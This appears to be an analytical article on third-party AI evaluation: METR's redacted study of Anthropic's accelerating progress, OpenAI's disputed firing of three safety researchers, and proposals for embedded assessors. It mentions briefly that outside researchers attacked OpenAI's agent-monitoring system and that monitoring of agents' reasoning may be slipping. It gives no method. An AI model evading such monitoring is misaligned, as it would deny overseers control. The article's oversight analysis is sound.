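METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving shows what evaluators can achieve with deep access and how little of the evidence may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training and computing, saw the scores of unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators, although the access was similar in some ways.

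METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution.

Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate from the same kind of test scores was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included newer internal models. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have claimed that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

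Anthropic had the right to redact private information. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public had to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the fullest account of this complaint. METR's staff were themselves uncertain how to interpret the data, which makes it a greater loss that other researchers can't try to interpret it.

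McCandlish partly accepted the criticism. In his reply, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote, "We redacted a lot", and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

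This is a serious argument for hiding the causes of the speedup, but a less convincing one for hiding its size. The redactions still limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News. A precise figure might be commercially sensitive, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weak evidence that access had made Anthropic more receptive, because the main conclusion supported its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down, and might also have impressed investors. Anthropic's response to a less welcome finding would be a better test. One such finding came from METR's reading of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was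 occurring".

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. McCandlish did not say in his reply whether she was right. He promised a company report within weeks on the pace of progress and where Anthropic stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic corrected its earlier account in that report and credited METR, this would be good evidence of uptake.

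METR has gained much deeper access since its first pilots, but its freedom to publish has not grown steadily. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that those pilots were under nondisclosure agreements and that nobody formally expected them to influence decisions about whether to release a model.

| Exercise | What METR could see | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
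| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | All the findings |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other private information | Its own private information, and its participation if it withdrew |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Everything except a broad summary, which it could redact |
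| Study of Anthropic's pace | Scores of unreleased models, data on training, and staff interviews | Private information, including most of the key evidence |

Publication could do a company much more damage when the evaluator has seen how its next model works, because a careless paragraph could reveal details useful to a rival. An evaluator who sees only a finished model learns little that a rival could use, so the company has little to lose if they publish.

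### Two accounts of three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* adds that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

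Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

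The three researchers fired by OpenAI wrote an open letter to its safety committees. They feared that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking freely, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

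OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had "uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) carries the full statement. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations and that it still intended to embed assessors. It declined to discuss the individual cases further.

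Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish personnel files or the information it says the researchers mishandled, so nobody can check its account. The researchers know what they told METR, but they may not know everything the company found. The public accounts don't rule out that the researchers broke a rule while doing their jobs in good faith, and that OpenAI enforced it more strictly because they were troublesome.

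The dismissals could affect embedded evaluation whichever side is right. An on-site evaluator depends on employees to explain which records matter and where the weak points are. If employees think a helpful answer might get them fired, they will probably refer the evaluator to a lawyer. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would also protect the company, which could then point to the rule an employee had broken.

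### Fear of leaks, and fear of losing access

Developers worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, as Reuters also reported in October. METR has worked with several competing companies, so one careless conversation could do harm. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

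The companies still have some reason to be nervous. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information either time. OpenAI's supervised visits and locked-down devices were a sensible response to this sort of risk, and evaluators could accept them without giving up any freedom to criticise.

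Evaluators have a different fear, which is that a company they offend may not invite them back. The company grants their access, supplies their tokens and may control what they publish. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and it has published plenty of criticism. But its own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that the relationship affected smaller decisions, and these could add up over several years of working with the same few companies.

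### Proposals, and what they would cost

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the most detailed proposals. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. They would start with how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do and whether its models are aligned. They would work continuously, which would let them check fixes and notice changes that a single visit would miss.

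Evaluators who stay at a company for months will come across secrets that have nothing to do with their work. The proposed protections include vetting, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take out of the building, and a period after leaving during which they may not join a rival. That last condition could make it harder to hire experts, most of whom could work for a developer instead. Long stays could also make evaluators more sympathetic to the people they assess. Rotating evaluators might help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

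Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including a list of recommendations that the developer had not addressed. The developer could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. This would rule out undisclosed redactions like those that OpenAI could make in the summary of its monitoring test. It would not have prevented Anthropic from hiding most of the key evidence if all of it really was sensitive, and someone would still have to decide what counted as sensitive. A second outside body could read the unredacted text and say whether it supported the conclusions, but that would mean trusting more people with the sensitive information.

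Quarterly reports would also be a lot of work. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took about 11 weeks, and a quarter has 13. One team could hardly do a study that deep every quarter at one company, let alone four, so most reports would have to be narrower or come from several teams. The companies' engineers would also lose time to interviews and data requests.

Pooled funding would stop developers from paying their own evaluators directly, but companies that paid into the pool might want a say in how the money was distributed. Government funding avoids that problem but could expose evaluators to political pressure. Under either arrangement, evaluators would still depend on developers for access, so the access terms would have to protect those who published unfavourable findings, perhaps by guaranteeing access for several years.

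The proposals most relevant to uptake concern follow-up. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and the developer would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report its progress. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government if nothing else worked. The NTSB pursues its recommendations in a similar way, except that these evaluators would already be inside the company to check the results. But companies host evaluators voluntarily, and some might be less willing to start if problems could be reported to a government.

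Checking whether repairs worked would be a quicker way to start. OpenAI could invite the METR and Redwood researchers back to repeat their attacks on its monitoring system, which might take days rather than weeks. The researchers would also need time to look for faults in the new parts of the system, because OpenAI was already expanding it during their original tests.
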